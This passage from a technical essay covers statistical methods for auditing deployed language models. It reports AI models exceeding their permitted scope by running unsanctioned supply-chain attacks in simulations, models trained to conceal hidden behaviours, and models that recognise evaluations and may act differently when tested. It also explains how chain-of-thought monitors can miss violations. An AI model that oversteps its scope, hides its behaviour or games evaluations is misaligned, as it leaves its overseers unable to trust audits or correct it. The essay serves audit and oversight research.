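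In practice, an auditor usually can't compute $T$ because they don't have access to the altered model. $T$ also picks up harmless differences, such as a new preference for bullet points. For an auditor who cares only about toxicity, the power of the test based on $T$ is an upper bound on the power of any test based on toxicity scores, since any such test is also a test based on the texts. None of the five testing studies described below reports this bound, although most of them used open-weight models.

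### A network that learns during the audit

Richter and colleagues train a network while the responses come in. The certified model and the deployed model answer the same prompt, and a scoring function gives the answers scores $s$ and $s'$. The network $\phi$ turns each score into a number between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and the auditor multiplies a running product by

$$\frac{1+\phi(s)-\phi(s')}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

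The null hypothesis allows the two score distributions to differ by up to $\epsilon$, measured as the largest difference in average output that any network of the chosen design could produce. Under the null hypothesis, the numerator's expected value is therefore at most $1+\epsilon$, which never exceeds $e^\epsilon$. Each factor is an e-value as long as the network has trained only on earlier prompts, so the auditor can reject the null hypothesis whenever the product reaches 20.

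The experiments used three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each was trained on unsafe answers to create known changes, and ten altered versions of each were saved. An automatic tool scored the responses for toxicity. With $\epsilon=0$ and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the altered Llama models closest to the original in almost 80% of the 48 runs.

To count false alarms, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself 24 times, using up to 4,000 prompts. The network's test gave one false alarm for Llama and none for the other two models. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, repeated after every batch of 25 prompts, gave two false alarms for each of two models and none for the third. These counts are too small to show whether one test gives fewer false alarms. When they compared each altered Llama model with itself, the network's test gave only about two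 false alarms in 240 runs, so its true false alarm rate is probably well below 5%. The researchers did not compare the power of the two tests.

The tolerance is hard to set. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama on tasks unrelated to toxicity and set the tolerance, $\epsilon$, to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing the original model's sampling settings. The test then detected all five retrained models. The distance is estimated by a trained network, and for some altered models the estimate kept rising until the network had used the entire dataset. An auditor who estimates the tolerance from a small sample may therefore set it too low.

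They also tried setting the tolerance to the distance produced by adding worked examples to a translation prompt. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this gave an $\epsilon$ of 0.0072, and the test nearly always distinguished Llama from Aya, a multilingual model, within 100 samples. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, adding examples changed the translations much more, and $\epsilon$ rose to 0.0604. The test then found no significant difference from a larger Aya model in ten runs of up to 600 samples. A tolerance based on prompt changes can therefore be too large for the test to detect a different model.

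When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the scoring function's toxicity scores, the test needed more samples but eventually reached the same detection rates as without the noise.

### Ranking the responses of a suspect model

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a provider is secretly serving a different model from the one it advertises. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model and a reference copy of the advertised model have the same response distribution for every prompt. The test uses a fixed statistic rather than a trained network.

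The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the suspect model, one request each, and draws 100 responses to each prompt from the reference copy. The reference model ranks all possible tokens by probability at each step, and a response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. A response made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero. For each prompt, the auditor then finds the percentile of the suspect response's score among the 100 reference scores, breaking ties at random. If the models are the same, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a Cramér-von Mises test measures how far they depart from that.

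Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with a kernel test from an earlier project, *Model Equality Testing*, and with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the same scores. Each test used 100 requests to the suspect model. They varied the share of requests answered by the altered model from 0 to 1 and averaged each test's power over that range. The table shows the results for quantised models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save money. A test that rejected at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

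| Altered model | Rank test | Kernel test | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

The rank test performed best on all the 4-bit models, but no test worked well on the 8-bit ones. Larger changes were easier to detect. When a hidden system prompt told the model to ignore its safety rules, the rank test scored between 0.858 and 0.895 and the kernel test between 0.753 and 0.816. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

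Part of the difference between the tests comes from calibration. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on a different type of graphics processor and tested them against the reference copies. Over 500 trials, the rank test rejected 6% to 9% of the time, the kernel test 8% to 14%, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test less than half a percent. Different processors can change a model's output slightly, so some of the rejections may be correct. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's rate is low because both sets of scores come from the same 100 prompts, which makes them more alike than the standard threshold assumes. A threshold set by simulation would probably give this test more power than the table shows.

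The comparison favours the rank test in two other ways. The rank test uses 10,000 responses from the reference model, while the kernel test uses only ten prompts with ten responses each. Zhu and colleagues also chose the rank test's score from five candidates by checking how well each separated original models from altered ones, including quantised models like those in the table.

Zhu and colleagues left out trained classifiers because these need too many requests, and because earlier work found that one such classifier could not detect quantisation. Those may be good practical reasons, but the experiment doesn't show how a trained statistic would perform with the same 100 requests. One of the rejected candidates, the reference model's log-probability, is half of the benchmark statistic. Since they also had the quantised models, they could have computed the other half and measured how much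 power was left to gain.

### When a harmless change is a real one

Rauba and colleagues test whether a change to the prompt or the model alters the meaning of the responses. They draw $k$ responses before the change and $k$ after it, and convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure the similarity of every pair of original responses, and of every pair of one original and one new response. The test statistic is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities, which measures how much their distributions differ.

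To compute the p-value, the test shuffles the responses between the "before" and "after" groups many times and recomputes the statistic each time. If the change has no effect, every shuffle is as likely as the original grouping, which limits the false-alarm rate without any assumption about the distribution of the text. The test shuffles the responses rather than the similarities because similarities that share a response are correlated.

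One experiment added "Act as" and a role before a medical question. Medical roles were expected to leave the answers unchanged, while other roles, such as a comedian or a child, were expected to change them.

| Significant changes at the 5% level | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Seven smaller models | 7 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. The seven results in the medical column may not be false alarms, because telling a model to act as a nurse can change its answers, even if it shouldn't. Nobody knows whether the null hypothesis was true in those cases.

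Rauba and colleagues also compared other models with GPT-4. The correct answer is clearer in this experiment, because different models almost certainly have different response distributions. Only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 differed significantly from GPT-4, so the test almost certainly missed the other differences. They note that these results depend on the number of responses they drew.

A third experiment changed patients' details in requests for heart-disease advice. Some changes, such as a new name, should not affect the advice, while others, such as a diagnosis of diabetes, should. The experiment measured how often the test detected each kind. When the test was allowed to flag 1% of the irrelevant changes, Phi-3 was the best model, and at 5% it was Mistral 7B. This comparison is useful for choosing a model, but the null hypothesis is still unsuited to the question. A name might have a tiny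 real effect on the advice, and with enough responses the test would flag it every time.

### Prompt wording as a nuisance parameter

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, show how easily a test can detect a real difference that no auditor would care about. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, allowing only yes or no as an answer, and then repeated the question with "R.A. Fisher". From 168,700 responses to each version, they estimated the probability of "yes" as 0.870 without the full stops and 0.948 with them. A two-sided 5% test would need only about 210 responses to each version to detect this difference with probability 0.8.

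Their solution is a composite null hypothesis. The user lists wordings that all count as the same question, and the null hypothesis is that the probability of "yes" for the new question equals the probability for at least one of them. The auditor samples $m$ wordings from the list, asks each one $r$ times, and computes

$$T=\min_{j}\left|\hat p_j-\hat p'\right|,$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the observed share of "yes" answers to wording $j$ and $\hat p'$ is the share for the new question. The test rejects if $T$ is above a threshold.

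The wording is much like a nuisance parameter, since it affects the responses but is not what the auditor is testing. The statistic uses whichever wording fits the new data best, just as the profile likelihood ratio uses the best-fitting value of an unknown error rate. This reduces power, as it did with the imperfect grader, because the auditor accepts any result that some harmless wording could explain and so can miss real changes of a similar size.

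The auditor chooses the wording but has to estimate a grader's error rate. To compare a certified model with a deployed one, the auditor can draw wordings at random from the same list for both. The null hypothesis is then that the models give the same answers on average over the list. This test can have more power, but it needs many wordings, because a thousand responses to one wording give little information about the rest of the list.

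Acharyya and colleagues tried their test on dozens of versions of the Fisher question, with a target level of 0.10. The test largely stopped rejecting when "RA" became "R.A.", but still had high power when "statistician" became "eugenicist". The change to "geneticist" affected the answers less, so the test needed more responses to detect it.

The method requires a lot of data. The smallest budget that satisfied the paper's condition for a valid test was two million responses. In one example with a budget of five million, the test used 26 wordings, 192,307 responses to each, and a threshold of 0.085. The paper's theorem gives a false-alarm probability of at most about 0.12 for these settings, slightly above the target, but its formula tends to overstate the true rate. Generating about 24 million responses for the whole experiment took 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $200,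 but these were one-word answers from a small model.

The validity result also assumes that the probabilities for harmless wordings are spread evenly over an interval. Acharyya and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated probabilities in the Fisher experiment did not meet this assumption. Longer responses would require a distance between whole distributions instead of the difference between two shares.

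### Limits on what any audit can detect

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, study models that may have seen some of a benchmark's questions in training. The null hypothesis is that the model saw none of them, and the alternative is that it saw a fraction $\delta$. Let $\chi^2$ be the chi-squared divergence between the model's behaviour on seen and unseen questions. For any test of $n$ questions at level $\alpha$, they prove that

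$$\text{power}\le\alpha+\tfrac12\sqrt{(1+\delta^2\chi^2)^n-1}.$$

If seeing a question does not change the model's behaviour, $\chi^2$ is zero and no test can have more power than its false-alarm limit. The same mathematics applies to any change that affects a random fraction of responses. In the three-answer example, $\chi^2$ is about 0.214. If the feared change affects only a tenth of requests, no test of 100 responses at the 5% level can have power above 0.29. This bound is loose, and the best possible power is nearer 0.12.

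Shihab and colleagues also derive a simple measure of how good a statistic is. A score's efficacy is the difference between its averages on seen and unseen questions, divided by its standard deviation on unseen ones. No score has an efficacy above $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the likelihood ratio reaches this limit. For small $\delta$, the number of responses needed for a power of 0.80 at the 5% level is approximately

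$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.486}{\delta\times\text{efficacy}}\right)^2.$$

With the feared change affecting a tenth of requests in the three-answer example, this gives the following numbers.

| Statistic | Efficacy | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.463 | 2,890 |
| Number of refusals | 0.459 | 2,940 |
| Number of compliances | 0.218 | 12,980 |

Compared with the best test, an auditor needs about 2% more responses when counting refusals and four and a half times as many when counting compliances. A researcher could likewise report how many responses a trained statistic needs relative to the best test.

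The formula fails when it gives a small number of responses. If the change affects every request, the formula gives 29, but the best test of 29 responses has a power of only about 0.63. Shihab and colleagues found the same problem in real models. They split collections of text at random and trained small language models on one half of each, so they knew which items each model had seen. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and text, a classifier given only the text could not tell the halves apart, so any difference in the model's behaviour had to come from training.

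The test used a fixed score, usually based on how unlikely the text was under the model, and a permutation test at the 5% level. In all nine cases, the formula gave too few items, and the power was between 0.01 and 0.74 instead of 0.80. Shihab and colleagues then chose the number of items by simulating the entire test on calibration data. In eight cases, this gave a power between 0.785 and 0.92, typically with about a third more items than necessary. In the ninth, they found no adequate number by simulation, so the procedure gave no recommendation. The formula had given 22 items for that case, which resulted in a power of 0.01.

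The check with the text-only classifier is important. In six earlier experiments, seen and unseen items came from different collections, and the false-alarm rate was only 0.009 to 0.045. But a classifier could separate the two kinds of item almost perfectly without using the model, so the apparent power may have come from differences in the text rather than the model's memory.

Another experiment, by Shihab and colleagues, shows why an altered model needs a matched control. They trained a small model on the answers to some benchmark questions, without the questions. The model then seemed to respond differently to those questions than to others, but an otherwise identical training run without the answers produced the same apparent effect. Over five pairs of runs, the average difference was close to zero. When the training data included the exact questions and answers, the effect was large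 in every pair.

They also specify a trained classifier that would approximate the likelihood ratio, but they did not run it, so their results don't show whether a trained statistic would have beaten the fixed scores.

### AuditBench as a set of alternatives

A fair comparison of trained and fixed tests needs many altered models, since a classifier could do well on one kind of change and badly on another. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty. Four models share each behaviour but differ in how they were trained to adopt it and not to admit it. After the stronger kind of concealment training, models admitted the behaviour in only about 1% to 2% of responses to direct questions.

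Sheshadri and colleagues use the models to compare tools for an AI agent that investigates them. The agent talks to a model, uses the tools it has been given and submits up to ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A separate language model judges whether any guess is right. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and more than 50% of the time with the best tools, which generate many varied prompts.

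These success rates are not statistical power, because the agent doesn't test a null hypothesis at a chosen significance level and its score doesn't include a false-alarm rate on unaltered models. Its task is also harder in one way, since it has to describe the behaviour as well as detect a difference.

However, the models are useful as alternatives for a test because they share a base model with published weights, which lets a researcher calculate $T$ exactly for each of them. Their changes in behaviour also range from obvious to nearly undetectable. One model flatters users in almost every response, while another gives unusually positive feedback only to people who say they work at Anthropic. An auditor using ordinary prompts would rarely trigger the second behaviour, so $\delta$ would be very small.

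The main danger is that a test might detect side effects of the training instead of the hidden behaviour. A suitable control would be a version of Llama given similar training but no hidden behaviour.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains a statistic against a specified behaviour distribution with nuisance parameters and measures how far its power falls below the optimum. Such a study on a language model may not exist yet. Richter and colleagues come closest in training. They define an ideal version of their test, which uses the best network of the chosen design, but don't measure how much worse the trained version is. Acharyya and colleagues handle a nuisance parameter and compare their statistic with one that uses the true probabilities, but they train no network and don't show that the statistic using the true probabilities is the most powerful. None of the studies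 compares the power of a trained classifier with that of a fixed statistic at equal numbers of queries.

The experiment could be run with existing models, using a certified Llama model as the specification and the AuditBench models as the alternatives. Sampling temperature is a convenient first nuisance parameter, because users may get any temperature within a range and the researcher can calculate the token probabilities at each one. The null hypothesis is that the responses came from the certified model at some temperature in that range.

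Unknown temperature makes both hypotheses composite, so $T$ alone no longer gives the optimum, but the researcher can still calculate a ceiling. Let $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_J$ be a grid of temperatures, with weights $w_j$ under the null hypothesis and $v_j$ under the alternative. The ceiling comes from the statistic

$$\frac{\sum_j v_j\prod_i p_1(y_i\mid x_i,\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j\prod_i p_0(y_i\mid x_i,\tau_j)}.$$

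A test that keeps its false-alarm probability at or below $\alpha$ at every temperature also does so on average over the weights $w_j$. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, its average power can't exceed that of the test based on this ratio. Any weights $w_j$ give a valid ceiling, so the researcher can try several sets and keep the lowest. If a trained test comes within a percentage point or two of that ceiling, it is nearly optimal. A large gap may mean that the trained test is weak, or that the ceiling is higher than any such test can reach.

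The trained and fixed tests should receive the same batches of, say, 50, 200 and 1,000 responses. The fixed tests could include the rank test, the kernel test and a simple average of behaviour scores. The researcher would also vary the number of simulated responses used for training, to see how many a trained test needs to outperform a fixed one. Every test needs a threshold set on fresh simulations, and its false-positive rate should be checked at temperatures between and beyond those used in training.

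About 2,000 batches per setting would give a standard error of roughly 0.01 for the power and 0.005 for the size. At 200 responses per batch, that is 400,000 responses from each model, which is a lot for a 70-billion-parameter model but manageable for a smaller one. Reusing responses across batches would reduce the number needed but make the estimates less certain.

The researcher should also train the classifier on ten of the behaviours and test it on the other four, since an auditor rarely knows in advance what has changed. If a test rejects the control model, which was retrained without a hidden behaviour, as often as it rejects the altered models, it has detected the retraining rather than the behaviour. If the specification allows harmless retraining, the null hypothesis should include the control, and the classifier must also learn to ignore the effects of that retraining.

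Once the experiment works for temperature, the researcher can also vary the prompt wording and add a grader with an unknown error rate. If the tests use only the grades, the ceiling from the token probabilities still applies, because grading the text adds no information about the model, but it may be far above what any test of the grades could achieve. For a few discrete grades, the researcher can estimate their probabilities directly from many simulations and calculate a tighter ceiling.

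## Audits of deployed systems and what they cannot show

An auditor of a deployed system, unlike the researchers in the experiments above, doesn't know which model produced each response. The provider may have altered the model without telling anyone. The auditor also has to assume that the error rates measured in experiments hold for the deployed system.

### Testing commercial endpoints against reference weights

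Many companies sell access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. A provider can quantise the model to cut costs, or add a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made), and customers may never find out. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats detecting such changes as a two-sample problem. The auditor draws prompts from a fixed list, collects equal numbers of responses from a reference copy and from the provider, and tests the null hypothesis that both have the same response distribution for every prompt.

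Their statistic uses a fixed kernel $k$, which counts the positions where two responses to the same prompt have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ are reference responses and $z$ and $z'$ are the provider's, the statistic estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,z).$$

If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the total is zero. Suppose two reference responses agree in 12 places on average, two provider responses agree in 20, and a reference response and a provider response agree in 13. The total is $12+20-2\times13=6$. The auditor sets the threshold by simulating from the reference copy or by shuffling the responses between the two groups.

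Gao and colleagues first validated the test on five models that they had quantised or watermarked themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 0.774 at the 5% level. Commercial endpoints often return text instead of tokens, so the audit had to compare characters, which is harder. When it compared characters, the test always detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, but it detected a watermarked version with probability 0.32 and an 8-bit version with probability 0.07.

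Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Meta's weights can reasonably run at full or half precision, so the null hypothesis allowed either, and the test rejected it only if the responses differed significantly from both. They repeated each test ten times at the 1% level and failed an endpoint if at least half the tests rejected. Eleven endpoints failed after a correction for using several sets of prompts: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate.

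Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the failures. If an endpoint matched the reference and the ten tests were independent, at least five would reject with a probability of about 2 in 100 million. The passes are weaker evidence. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, yet all its endpoints passed, which is unsurprising if they used 8-bit weights. (Liang co-founded Together AI, and the paper discloses this.)

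### A different model may still meet the specification

The endpoints that failed differ from Meta's weights, but this does not show that they break any rule about behaviour. Suppose a provider's model complies, asks questions and refuses in exactly the proportions that the three-answer specification requires, but begins every response with "Sure". The extra word shifts all the later text, so few positions match the reference, and the kernel test would probably reject the model even though it meets the specification.

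Harmless training can have a similar effect. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on computer code, the test detected a change in how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs, with a power above 0.5 after one pass through the data. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggested that even a change of graphics processor may have this effect.

The size of the difference is also a poor guide to its importance. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, measured by kernel distance. On HumanEval, a set of automatically marked programming exercises, this distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between versions. Some versions were far apart simply because they failed the same exercises in different ways.

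A match with the reference does not prove compliance, because the reference may itself violate the specification. An equality test is most useful as a warning that earlier evidence about the certified model may no longer apply. To test compliance directly, the auditor can replace the kernel with one that depends only on the relevant behaviour, such as whether a response is a refusal, and allow a tolerance. This test ignores harmless changes in wording but misses any violation that the chosen behaviour doesn't capture.

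### Attack rates in AISI's simulations

An audit can also measure how often a model does something forbidden. On 28 September 2026, AISI published results from simulated cybersecurity tasks in which it looked for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software through outside components it relies on). GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

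Help Net Security does not give the number of runs, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier that month, gives counts from AISI's testing. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first rate is 12.0%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%, so chance can't explain the gap between it and 29.2%. The scenarios, the settings or the version of the model probably changed. A different definition of an attack seems a less likely explanation, because the later figure counts completed attacks, which should make it lower.

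We can use the percentages for Astra and Sol to test whether both models attack at the same rate in these scenarios. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with that few runs, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.006, so Astra's higher rate is probably not due to chance.

To test one model against a specification, the auditor also needs a permitted rate. If the limit is 1%, 60 attacks in 499 runs clearly show a violation. Two attacks in 500 runs are consistent with compliance, but an auditor who presumes violation gets a p-value of 0.12 and can't certify the model. If the specification forbids such attacks altogether, one real attack is enough to reject the model. The size of the test, its probability of rejecting a compliant model, then depends entirely on the grader. A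 grader that wrongly flags one harmless run in 250 would flag an average of two runs in 500 for a model that never attacks.

The scenario is a nuisance parameter, and the wording of the instructions changed the rate by a factor of thirty. If a share $w$ of real assignments leave the scope open and the rest state it, the overall rate is about $0.4\%+11.6\%\times w$. The system then meets a 5% limit only if $w$ is below about 0.4, and AISI's runs don't measure $w$.

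Safeguards are another nuisance parameter. AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, so the rates describe the model alone. Auditing the product customers use would require runs with the classifiers on.

Unclear instructions may also have affected agents' behaviour outside simulation. In an earlier exercise with live internet access, AISI tested seven models over 122 runs, and some agents took unsanctioned action against real targets. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope but did not say how the agents could use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

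### Repeated responses to the same prompt

The false-alarm rates of the refusal-counting tests assume that responses are independent. But Larsen found that responses to the same prompt are often alike, and a provider can make them identical. Fireworks, for example, had disclosed that it used semantic caching, which stores an answer and returns it for similar requests.

The table shows what happens to the ten-refusal test if the system always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The system meets the specification, so it refuses 5% of prompts.

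| 100 responses from | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 prompts, once each | 0.028 |
| 50 prompts, twice each | 0.10 |
| 20 prompts, five times each | 0.26 |
| 10 prompts, ten times each | 0.40 |

If the answers to a prompt are only correlated, with correlation $\rho$, then $n$ responses with $m$ per prompt carry as much information about the average rate as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

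independent ones. With $\rho=0.3$ and ten responses to each of 100 prompts, 1,000 responses are worth about 270.

Sending each prompt once avoids the problem, unless a cache treats similar prompts as the same. An auditor who needs several responses per prompt can resample whole prompts instead of single responses, or fit a model with a separate effect for each prompt. AISI has released HiBayES, a framework for this kind of layered data. Gao and colleagues compare responses only with others to the same prompt, which cancels out differences between prompts. However, their conclusions apply only to the 20 or 25 prompts on their lists.

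When testing agents, the auditor should also count runs rather than individual forbidden actions, as AISI did in its simulations, because several forbidden actions in one run can have a common cause.

### Silent updates

A provider can change a model during an audit or right after it. Suppose the three-answer system meets its specification for the first 50 responses, and an update then raises its refusal rate to 0.15 for the other 50. The power of the ten-refusal test falls from 0.94 to 0.55. If the update comes after the audit, the result may be correct only for the earlier version of the model.

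A model's name may not identify which version was tested. OpenAI warns in the system card that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. The tests change as well. Within three weeks of publishing the card, OpenAI had corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because of a misconfiguration, and had updated some of its alignment evaluations.

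Continuous monitoring with e-values keeps its false-alarm guarantee, but a long period of good behaviour can delay detection. In the three-answer example, the logarithm of the running product falls by about 0.053 per response while the system is compliant, reaching about −26.5 after 500 responses. If the feared change then happens, the product takes about 410 more responses to reach 20, whereas a test started at the time of the change would take about 41. Dividing the initial stake among many starting times, as Zhou and colleagues did, prevents most of this delay.

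The auditor should also record the date and version of every response. Gao and colleagues' test can then be used to compare an endpoint's current responses with its earlier ones. When comparing a provider with a live reference copy, the auditor should alternate requests between them so that changes over time are easier to see.

### Graders that treat models differently

Grading errors mostly weaken a comparison between models if their rates are the same for every model, but they can create a false difference if the rates vary. Suppose two models each break a rule in 5% of 500 runs, and the grader catches 90% of the violations by either one. If it wrongly flags 2% of the first model's good runs and 8% of the second's, the flagged rates are about 6.4% and 12.1%. A two-sided test at the 5% level then has a 0.88 probability of finding a significant difference between the models. Unequal error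 rates can also hide a real difference if they offset it.

OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol may have this problem. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both models continue it. A monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0002.

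However, the monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than earlier models' to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught a violation by Astra only 47% as often as one by Sol, and made no false flags, the two models' true violation rates would be equal. The evidence doesn't show that detection differs this much, but the p-value can't rule it out.

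The remedy is to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each model, using human labels. This is difficult when violations are rare. If the monitor had missed half of Astra's violations, the more than 54,000 unflagged tasks would contain about 34 missed violations, and a random check of 1,000 of those tasks would be expected to find fewer than one. Planting known violations in the data takes less work, and OpenAI uses synthetic examples to check its monitor, but planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones. AISI has published a framework for assessing a grader's reliability and answering the main research question in the same analysis.

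### Scenarios unlike real use

Evaluators often choose difficult prompts because easy ones reveal little. OpenAI builds many of its safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and says that the error rates do not represent average use. Such prompts are good for finding faults and comparing models, but a test that uses them can overstate how often a system breaks a rule in use. In the earlier example where half the sampled requests were borderline, the ten-refusal test fails a compliant system with probability 0.48. Prompts that are easier than real ones make the test less likely to detect a noncompliant system.

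An auditor who knows how common each kind of scenario is can weight the results to match, but weighting can't correct for kinds that the auditor never included. AISI based its supply-chain evaluation on incidents that had already happened, and it calls the detection of new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question", as Help Net Security reports.

### When a system can recognise a test

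All these remedies assume that the system responds to a request in an audit as it would in real use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what happens if this assumption fails.

In his framework, a system's response can depend on the conversation $h$ so far and on a cue $z$, anything the system can observe that is correlated with being tested. Let $\mathcal{H}_E$ be the conversations that can occur in an evaluation $E$. Suppose two hypotheses about the system, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, give the same response probabilities for every conversation in $\mathcal{H}_E$ and every cue that occurs in $E$, but different probabilities elsewhere. For instance, under $\theta$ the system might always follow its specification, and under $\theta'$ it might follow it only when tested.

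The proof is short. The evaluation collects data only from conversations in $\mathcal{H}_E$, where the two hypotheses agree, so every possible data set $D$ has the same probability under both:

$$P_\theta(D)=P_{\theta'}(D).$$

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 whatever the auditor observes. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, even the best test has no more power than its size, and collecting more responses does not help. Suppose the three-answer system refuses 5% of the time when it recognises a test and 15% of the time in real use. If it recognises every test, the ten-refusal test rejects with probability 0.028, the same as for an honest system.

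The theorem holds even if the system can't recognise tests, because every test is finite and two hypotheses can always agree on the tested conversations and differ on the others. Random sampling normally solves this problem. If the auditor draws test requests at random from real ones, the untested requests are on average like the tested ones. But this doesn't work if the system recognises tests, because it can then answer the same request differently in a test and in use.

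Santos-Grueiro says that any correlation between the cue and the evaluation is enough, which seems too strong as a guide to practice. The theorem assumes that the two hypotheses agree perfectly during testing, but a system with only a weak cue will sometimes mistake a test for real use and misbehave. An audit is then still possible, but the number of responses it needs rises steeply as recognition improves. If the three-answer system recognises 90% of test requests, its refusal rate under test is 6%. By the formula from Shihab and colleagues, the best test would then need about 2,900 responses for a power of 0.80. At 99% recognition, it would need about 290,000.

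Santos-Grueiro's conclusion is also about alignment as a hidden property of the system, whereas an auditor with a behavioural specification only needs the probabilities of the system's responses in use. He accepts that tests can find particular failures and show what a system does under the tested conditions. The harder question for an auditor is whether the system behaves the same way in use.

### How often models recognise tests

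When OpenAI compared models on past coding tasks, it found signs in the chain of thought that Astra suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in six environments designed to provoke deception or sabotage. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

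These figures may understate recognition, because they count only suspicions that the model wrote down, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought. Models can also learn a lot from their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

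A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. When OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. This is some evidence that voiced suspicion did not produce Astra's advantage, but it can't exclude an effect from unvoiced suspicion.

Recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the 29.2% figure greatly overstates the risk in real use. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described real systems as simulated and then acted out of scope, so real systems have little protection from a model that attacks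 only when it believes its environment is simulated.

### Sampling real use or imitating it

One reply to Santos-Grueiro is to make tests indistinguishable from real use. If a system can't tell them apart, its behaviour can't depend on the difference. OpenAI's use of past tasks is a step in this direction, since only the final turn and the responses from software tools are simulated. To measure realism, OpenAI paired real conversations with simulated ones and asked Sol to pick the real one from each pair. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time for Astra, compared with the 50% that perfect imitation would give.

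This figure is hard to interpret. Other models had produced many of the original conversations, so Sol may have detected differences in Astra's style instead of faults in the simulation. Astra may also detect faults that Sol misses. A judge's failure to tell two things apart is weak evidence that they are the same, as ATLAS noted about its second classifier.

Realistic tests make it harder for a system to behave well only when tested, but in practice even near-perfect realism can't guarantee that violations are rare in use. If the total variation distance between what a system observes in tests and in use is $D$, the probability of any behaviour can differ between the two by at most $D$. With $D=0.01$, a violation rate of 0.06% in testing could be as high as 1.06% in use. To guarantee a rate below 0.1%, the auditor would need $D$ to be below about 0.0004. The best possible judge of whether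 a single conversation came from testing or use would then be right 50.02% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% takes millions of comparisons.

Auditors can avoid this problem by sampling the system's responses in real use, which are what the specification covers. The inference then holds for the period and the users sampled. Sampling real use requires the provider's cooperation and protection for users' privacy, and a serious violation may already have caused harm by the time an auditor finds it. Models are also harder to compare this way, since people may give them different tasks. A new model has no real use to sample before its release, which is when a test would be most valuable.

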